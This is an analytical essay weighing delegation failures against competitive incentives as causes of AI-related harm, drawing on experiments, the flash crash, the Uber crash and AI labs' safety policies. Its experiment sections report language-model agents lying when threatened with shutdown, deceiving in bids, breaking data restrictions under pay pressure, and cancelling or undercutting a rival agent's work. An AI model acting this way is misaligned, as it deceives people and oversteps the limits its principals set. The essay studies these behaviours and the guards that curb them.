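| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
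| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose, but from a low starting point. Qwen's increase in misleading sales claims amounts to about four more pitches among 1,024 products. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, but Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods. The election figures it pairs come from different models.

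When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19% from its original level, and misleading sales claims by 18%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also tested sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is close to the simulated gain, but it shows only that the trained pitches are more persuasive.

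Both accounts can explain this result. On the incentive account, misleading pitches win customers but harm the buyers. On the delegation account, the principal asked for both success and truthfulness, but the training rewarded only success. El and Zou can't separate these explanations because they had no comparison group that trained without a rival. A monopolist could train a model on which pitches make customers buy, and the model might learn to mislead them just as well. One useful further experiment would keep the rivalry but also reward accuracy. Another would use the same training without a rival, asking the audience only whether it would buy.

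Other experiments suggest that the prospect of losing rarely makes a model lie. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested models in games under three conditions. No model lied when nothing was at stake. When the researchers defined an outcome as a loss for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in about 1.3% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 0.3%. When they threatened to shut the model down, those rates rose to 27% and 42%. GPT-4o never lied. The threat changed the reward but not the task, as the incentive account requires, but GPT-4o's results show that the same reward can have no effect on a different delegate.

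*Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid against each other for work and varied whether their instructions allowed deception. The agents usually deceived even when the instructions didn't mention it. Explicit permission raised the study's measure of deception density in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but it did not help agents win. In bidding over several rounds, the more successful models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it. Since the instructions changed the amount of deception while competition stayed constant, principals had some influence even in a competitive setting.

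*MemeEconomy* (2026) fits the incentive account less well. Ten agents chose content for different forums and competed for karma, the points users earn for posts on the forum site Reddit. Agents that chose harmful content less often tended to finish higher, and nine of the ten would have scored better without it. Penalties did not deter them. If harmful content lowers an agent's score, competition can't be the reason a competent agent chooses it, so the agents more likely judged badly. With only ten agents, though, the correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harmful content and finishing higher could be due to chance.

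### People in a race

Most experiments on competition use language models, which may not behave as company managers would. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people instead. Each played a company in a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The leader at the end won 100 units, which tied players shared.

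Unsafe development could lead to a setback that wiped out the winner's earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

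The payoffs suggest an explanation for this result, which seems to count against a theory based on rewards. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players are always safe, each earns 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them is instead unsafe in a single round, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 units at stake. One unsafe round in nine carries a 10% risk when the maximum is 90%, so the player expects about 99 units. With a maximum of 60%, the player expects about 103. The incentive to be unsafe once is therefore nearly the same in both groups. Expected payoffs differ substantially between the groups only if both players are unsafe throughout. Each then expects about 27 units at 60% and about 7 at 90%, compared with 59 if both are always safe.

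After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with their rival and had last played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. The incentive account predicts this pattern, but players who merely copied each other would also produce it.

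The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, a player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but the statistical support depends on which other factors the analysis includes. By contrast, among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say these patterns come from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause.

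They also kept the rivalry the same in every group, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the lorry makers' shortcuts mostly hurt other people. The delegation account can't explain the results, because nobody delegated anything. The experiment does show that people will take substantial risks in a race even when no AI system is involved that could misunderstand them.

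Handing decisions to a machine may also change how hard the other side competes. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), an auction experiment with 1,395 people in Britain, found that participants escalated against a rival described as human and held back against one described as an optimising machine. This result concerns a label in a short online game, but if it holds more widely, a researcher who changes the delegation may also change the competition.

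### Changing both at once

An experiment that compares the two accounts fairly would have to vary the quality of delegation and the strength of competition separately, and test every combination. Two studies from 2026 come close to this design.

In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an AI agent a restricted file from its own organisation, Alpha. The agent could pass the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta, but sending the file to Beta generally required approval. The outside route always earned 10 points, and asking for approval first earned 9. The inside route earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, which created four levels of pressure to go outside. The experiment combined these levels with six ways of setting the rules, in 2,304 trials on four models.

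When the agent had no rule about other organisations, it never broke the restriction at equal pay but broke it in 20.8% of trials when the inside route paid 2. A short rule reduced violations across all pay levels from 12% to 7%. A detailed rule, which explained that converting a file to another form did not lift the restriction, reduced them to none in 384 trials, even when the inside route paid more. A software guard that checked the file's original permission also prevented all violations. It blocked attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the job properly.

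The results support the delegation account, but partly by design, since an agent given no rule can comply only by luck. The incentive account also would not predict the effect of pressure. The approval route always earned 9 points, so breaking the restriction never gained the agent more than one point over the best permitted choice. Yet violations rose from about 13.5% on average at the two middle levels of pressure to 20.8% at the highest. The agents seem to have reacted to the poor inside route and overlooked the approval route, which is a mistake rather than a sensible response to rewards. The experiment had no rival, so it tested financial pressure, not competition.

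*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) did include a rival. Two copies of the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each had a written assignment covering only its own release, but its technical permissions also let it cancel the other's jobs. A finished release scored 100 and an unfinished one 0.

Kanchi rewarded some agents with their own score and others with 50 points plus half the difference between their score and their rival's. Suppose an agent will miss its deadline while its rival is on track to score 100. Under the first reward, the agent gets 0 whatever it does to the rival. Under the competitive reward, it gets 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0 if it leaves the rival alone, and 50 if it sabotages the rival so that both score 0.

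Kanchi also varied whether the system's list of available actions included cancelling the rival's jobs and, when it did, whether it stated the consequences. The agent could cancel the jobs even when the list left that option out. The table shows how often an agent interfered, combining results for three models, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| How the system presented the action | Paid on own score | Paid relative to the rival |
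|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0 of 312 trials | 0 of 312 trials |
| On the list, consequences not stated | 0 of 156 | 29 of 156 (19%) |
| On the list, consequences stated | 9 of 156 (6%) | 118 of 156 (76%) |

Competition caused no interference when the action was not on the list, and even the most suggestive list caused very little when an agent's pay depended only on its own work. Either taking the action off the list or paying each agent only for its own work would therefore have prevented nearly all the harm. The incentive account could have predicted the difference between the columns and the delegation account the difference between the rows, but neither alone explains the result in the bottom right-hand cell.

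The models differed a good deal within these totals. Competition without stated consequences had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5. Some of GLM-5's zeros are doubtful because it often returned no text. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of the 1,247 trials where Kanchi checked, so the experiment doesn't show agents giving up a legitimate route that would have worked.

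In a second simulated workplace, where agents handled security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine trials out of ten when the list stated the consequences. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did, and usually explained that interfering would be harmful or unfair. Each model had only ten trials, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. But if the result holds, it complicates the idea that a good delegate pursues whatever its principal rewards, because these agents gave up points under the reward they were given, which left their rivals better off.

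Kanchi then tested controls on the older models in a version of the security task that both agents had time to complete. Without controls, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 trials, and its rival missed a deadline in 15 trials. A guard that blocked any action on the rival's incident reduced both figures to zero. Agents could still hurt a rival in a permitted way, by exaggerating the severity of their own incident to jump the queue. They did so in a few trials. In one of these, a second kind of guard blocked direct interference, but the rival still missed its deadline. The remaining harm was small in this experiment, but an advocate of the incentive account would expect some to remain, because the guard left the reward for hurting a rival in place.

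Communication is another possible remedy. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents competed for resources in a game where they could attack one another. The agents were less likely to die out when they announced their next attack, but this didn't end the conflict. Communication also gave them a way to deceive each other. Some agents lied without permission, and lying was more common when it was permitted.

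No published experiment with human principals seems to have varied both delegation and competition. Researchers could recruit people to run small delivery firms, each with an AI dispatcher. Half would be allowed to test their dispatcher, write it a detailed brief and stop it at any time, while the others could give it only a one-line goal. In each half, some firms would earn money for their own deliveries, and others would compete for a single prize. The dispatchers could save time by taking risks that reduced a donation to charity, so the harm would fall on someone outside the game.

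If the delegation account is right, poor delegation should cost the charity money even when firms aren't competing. If the incentive account is right, the prize should cost it money even when delegation is good. If serious harm occurs only when both conditions are bad, as in Kanchi's result, fixing either one would prevent it, so a government could choose the cheaper remedy. If each condition causes harm without the other, the government would need both remedies.

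Researchers would need to extend the design by varying the number of firms and letting some participants decide how carefully to delegate. The number of firms should vary because the delegation account's boldest claims concern many principals with many systems, and none of these experiments changed the number of principals while holding everything else constant. Participants should have a choice because competition may cause harm by making delegation worse. If testing a dispatcher slows them down in the race, people competing for the prize may skip the tests. An experiment that only assigns good or bad delegation at random would miss that harm and understate the importance of competition.

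## How well does each account explain the 2010 flash crash and the 2018 Uber crash?

Investigators reconstructed both crashes almost second by second. The flash crash involved many firms trading through many programs, while the Uber crash involved one company and one experimental driving system. Critch and Krueger cite the flash crash, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Uber crash.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

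On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against movements in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation that autumn in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, later studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it.

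Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

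Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and hold very little at any one time. Kirilenko and colleagues counted only 16 such accounts among more than 15,000, but these accounts made up about a third of all trading on the preceding days. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fast traders absorbed the selling for about nine minutes, sold off what they had bought over the next three, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half because few other buyers had appeared.

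By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. Few buyers were left when those orders took effect.

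### The flash crash as failed delegation

The fund's program did what the fund had asked, but the instruction left out price. A person selling $4.1 billion of contracts would slow down when buyers disappeared. The CFTC and SEC found that the same fund had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, with traders entering some orders by hand and using programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The markets on the two days were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is unusually close to one because the same principal delegated almost the same task with a different instruction.

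The 9% rule also created a feedback loop. When fast traders passed contracts among themselves, they raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that this probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

An invented example shows how strong the loop could become. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and every contract the program sells leads fast traders to trade k more among themselves. If the program sells S contracts a minute, the total volume is 20,000 + (1 + k)S. The program's pace settles where S is 9% of that volume, so

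S = 1,800 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

If the program's selling triggers no extra trading, it sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract it sells triggers k more contracts of trading, it sells about 3,900 a minute when k is 5 and about 9,500 when k is 8. Once k passes roughly 10, the pace keeps rising every minute. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute, so its average pace was well short of a runaway. A price limit would have broken the loop at any value of k.

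The fast traders' programs did not malfunction either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these firms' trading and price movements was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. Each system apparently served its owner as usual, as the delegation account predicts for multi/multi cases. Investors who had placed stop-loss orders repeated the fund's mistake on a small scale by telling their brokers when to sell without setting a lowest acceptable price.

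### The flash crash as a problem of incentives

An advocate of the incentive account would start with the offers to buy that had already disappeared before 2:32. Anyone who stands ready to buy all day may end up holding contracts while the price falls. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which traders choose positions too small to absorb a sudden wave of selling, because staying in the market costs money. Their data fit the model. The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower firms that also bought and sold all day never held more than 1,500, while the sale was for 75,000.

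These limits made sense for each firm. The E-mini market did not require firms to keep buying, and a firm that kept buying alone would have taken most of the losses while everyone else got most of the benefit. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell sharply. Better comprehension, instruction or control would not have made their owners want to hold more, and owners who understood what was coming might have left sooner.

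The incentive account is much weaker on the fund's instruction. The 9% rule gave the fund no advantage over rivals and exposed it to terrible prices on its own sale, so competition doesn't explain why someone would choose it.

Neither account, in its simple version, easily explains what happened after the pause. The program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, in six or seven minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. So the instruction did its damage only when buyers were scarce. But the pause hadn't changed anybody's pay, yet the buyers came back, which suggests that many people were willing to buy at those prices and needed a few seconds to find out that others were too. That resembles Jervis's stag hunt more than his prisoner's dilemma.

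The details of the sale remain in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, believes the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, whereas the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders took whatever price was available. If Nanex is right, the program pushed the price down less directly than the regulators thought, and the actions of other market participants explain more of the crash.

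| Fact | Account it favours | Change that might have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's program ignored price and time | Delegation | A price limit, or a sale spread over hours |
| Fast traders' volume sped up the program | Delegation | A pace that did not depend on recent volume |
| Few offers to buy remained before the sale began | Incentive | A duty to keep offering to buy, or payment for doing so |
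| A five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini | Delegation, weakly | An earlier pause that also covered individual shares |

### Navinder Sarao

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, responded to the regulators' findings in October 2010 by saying that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton's statement, *Crash Cart*). In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, at the request of American prosecutors. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about how much selling or buying there is. They said that on the day of the crash his false orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all standing offers to sell E-minis.

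Sarao pleaded guilty in Chicago in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement. The spoofing count could not have covered the crash, because Congress did not explicitly outlaw spoofing until July 2010, two months later. The wire fraud count covered a years-long scheme that prosecutors connected to the crash. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much of the fall he had caused.

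Sarao's false offers to sell may have scared off some buyers, which would have helped create the thin market in which the fund's program did so much damage. But he had used similar tactics on many other days without causing a crash, and by the authorities' own account he had switched his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reanalysed the day's trading and concluded that spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, which they blamed on market conditions combined with the large sale.

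Kirilenko and colleagues can't determine whether spoofing contributed to the 2010 flash crash, because spoofing works through orders that are never filled and their data contain only orders that ended in a trade. Their finding that the fast traders behaved normally is therefore compatible with someone having deceived those traders' programs.

Sarao's part fits neither account, because it was misuse by one person for profit. The delegation account might explain why his deception worked, since programs that read other people's orders as honest signals were badly prepared for deceptive ones, but it doesn't explain why he attempted it. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that he made a fragile market somewhat more fragile. The crash would probably have happened without him, but a price limit on the fund's sale might well have prevented it.

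### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

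The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

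The software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to any emergency that called for hard braking, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It didn't warn the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its braking limit. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

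By then, the system could not have stopped the car in time within Uber's braking limit. According to the NTSB's measurements, the car was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second, so it had to decelerate at about 19.3² / (2 × 22.3), or 8.4 metres per second squared. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at about 9 on that road, but Uber's limit was 7. Braking at 7 from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, or to about 35 mph if the software had also respected Uber's limit on how abruptly braking could build up.

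Rafaela Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, was supposed to be the safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

### The Uber crash as failed delegation

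Uber lacked all three abilities that the delegation account requires. It did not adequately comprehend its system's weakness with people crossing mid-block, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained operators to expect such people. It instructed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Its control depended on one operator, who had driven the route 73 times with the system engaged.

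The weakness in control was predictable. The NTSB reviewed research from industry, aviation and air traffic control showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that another operator would be looking at a phone.

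Later tests suggest that better delegation would have been enough. Uber reran the crash in simulation with newer software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations on Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But independent track tests in Britain also found that an ordinary Volvo of the same model would stop in time or slow down a great deal.

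### Was Uber under pressure?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing nine months before the NTSB adopted its findings, gave a different reason for the missing automatic braking. They wrote that Uber's engineers feared an oversensitive braking system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. On this reading, better technology or more skilled engineers would not have been enough, because the same pressure would have pushed the engineers into another dangerous shortcut.

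The NTSB's explanation is more mundane. Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's self-driving system and Volvo's emergency braking could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber said it held back hard braking because false alarms could make the car swerve or stop violently for no reason. There was also a safety argument for that caution, since Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the distracted operator, Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona, but not commercial pressure.

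Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give the impression that a working emergency brake went unused even though the car had clearly detected the victim. The car did detect something early, but Uber's software did not identify a threat until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, the full braking it was permitted to use would have made the collision less severe but would not have prevented it.

These technical reasons do not rule out competitive pressure. They came from the companies, which had little motive to tell a federal investigator that they had been in a hurry. The technical problems could also be fixed. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, restored the factory braking and removed the one-second delay. A less hurried company could have done this work before testing at 45 mph on public roads.

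The NTSB recorded one decision that fits the incentive account well. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to make notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, and told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. It was trading a safeguard for faster development, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model trade safety for speed. The rules allowed this, since Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission if a person was in the car, and the federal government asked only for voluntary safety reports.

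The evidence shows that Uber cut corners, but the incentive account needs the stronger claim that almost any company in its position would have done the same. The NTSB investigated one company and found failures that competition does not obviously explain. For example, Uber had no safety manager and did not follow its own drug-testing policy. Uber could also have prevented this death on its own, so the crash was not structural under the single-agent test, even if the general level of risk from test cars was.

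| Fact | Account it favours | Change that would probably have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The software forgot Herzberg's movements whenever it reclassified her | Delegation | Keeping the record of an object's position |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Delegation on the NTSB's reasons, incentive on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's | Solving the radar conflict before testing |
| The operator was watching her phone, and Uber rarely checked | Delegation | An alarm when the operator looks away |
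| Uber cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars | Incentive | A second person in every car |
| Arizona did not review Uber's safety plans | Incentive | A permit that depended on an adequate plan |

### Two guilty pleas

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor's office found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

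Both events led to a guilty plea, so neither is a clean example of a harm without a culpable actor. A conviction establishes wrongdoing but not how much of the harm resulted from it, and the two cases differ on this. Vasquez's inattention was almost certainly necessary for Herzberg's death, because an alert operator would probably have stopped the car. Sarao's fraud was a real crime but may have contributed little to the flash crash.

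The pleas also came late. Anyone classifying the flash crash in 2010 would have followed Chilton and recorded that it had no single culprit, but five years later prosecutors charged someone. Saying that a harm had no culpable actor is therefore a claim about everyone's conduct, including that of people nobody has investigated yet. Few large harms can meet that standard for long, because investigators who look hard at a large organisation or a busy market will usually find someone who broke a rule.

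Both events better fit the messier case, in which people did wrong but their faults are too small to account for the damage. The courts' verdict on the Uber crash probably leaves out some of the blame. By Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes, Uber's managers share it, because they had 18 recent cases of operators using phones. Uber had also tried punishing individual operators, dismissing nine of them, but the operator in the Tempe crash still looked at a phone while driving.

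## Has competition kept AI developers from slowing down?

Uber had little reason to tell federal investigators that it was in a hurry. The two accounts are easier to test on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because these companies publish their safety policies, and some cite competition as a reason for what they will and won't promise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have left the fullest record.

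### What each account predicts

If the incentive account is right, a developer's safety promises should depend on what its rivals do, since promising to be careful alone could make it fall behind. We should also expect few expensive pauses unless rivals pause too, and frequent calls for restraint by everyone, because developers that want to slow down but can't risk doing it alone have a reason to want a common rule. A long, expensive pause while rivals pressed ahead would be evidence against this account.

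If the delegation account is right, we would expect developers to pause when a system goes beyond its instructions, stop the kind of work in which they lost control, and resume once they can oversee it better. Their rivals' actions should make little difference. If a company resumed because a rival had released a new model, without having improved its own oversight, that would be evidence against this account.

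### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* governs models that become dangerously capable in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version, defines two levels. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

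The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

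An invented example shows what the conditions allow. Suppose the safeguards of four developers stop 95, 95, 95 and 60 of every 100 dangerous requests. Anyone with bad intentions would already be using the fourth developer's model, so each of the other three could honestly conclude that dropping to 70 would add little risk. All three would still have stronger safeguards than the fourth developer, whose safeguards determine how far theirs may fall. But if the fourth developer then improved its safeguards to 95, the weakest safeguards on the market would stop only 70 requests, instead of the 95 they would have stopped if the others had not dropped.

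In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It explained the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy had presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments.

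An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. The main promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
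| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and one is careless or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

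The last row is an inference from the other three. It describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous, which may also be the usual situation. If Anthropic had five close competitors and were 90% sure of each one's safeguards, independently, it could be only about 59% sure that all five were adequate, which is hardly strong evidence. The first row resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which everyone knows the leader's position and the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

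These documents are good evidence for the incentive account because two rival companies each made their promises depend on what others do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

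Competition is only part of Anthropic's explanation, though. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Under the delegation account, this is a failure of comprehension, although rapid releases make it worse. Some of the planned safeguards might also have been impossible for any company alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible".

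Anthropic says it adopted safeguards without waiting for other developers where it could do so at reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of its first, in 2023. Someone who attributes AI harms to competitive incentives can accept both claims, since competition matters most when safeguards are costly. If both claims are right, a careful company can sometimes lead its rivals to adopt safeguards, as long as those safeguards cost little.

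Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it expected competition to make the promise too damaging to keep. Its argument is a more careful version of the excuse Thompson considers, that someone else would have done it anyway. Anthropic has a better claim to that excuse than a company that said nothing, because it has pressed for common rules, but its claim would be stronger if it had kept the promise until a rival forced the choice.

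In April, after readers had questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In July, the policy said that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. Neither statement binds the company. A hunter in Jervis's stag hunt needs to know that the others will stay at their posts, so these statements give other developers little assurance.

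### Asking to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A few days later, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatories. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison describes their worry as intense competitive pressure while AI speeds up AI research. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

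The incentive account predicted such an appeal and the reason the signatories gave for it. But signing required very little sacrifice, so a company that meant to carry on at full speed could also endorse the statement and gain some credit for it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. That can't be confirmed from the statement, because companies in a stag hunt might sign it too. In both games, everyone does better when all hold back than when nobody does. The difference matters for the tools the signatories asked for, because inspections might be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma would also call for penalties.

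Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) came closer to an offer that would require a sacrifice. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down. Coordinating the pace would, but Anthropic needed others to join it, as we would expect if the incentive account were right.

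### What made the companies pause

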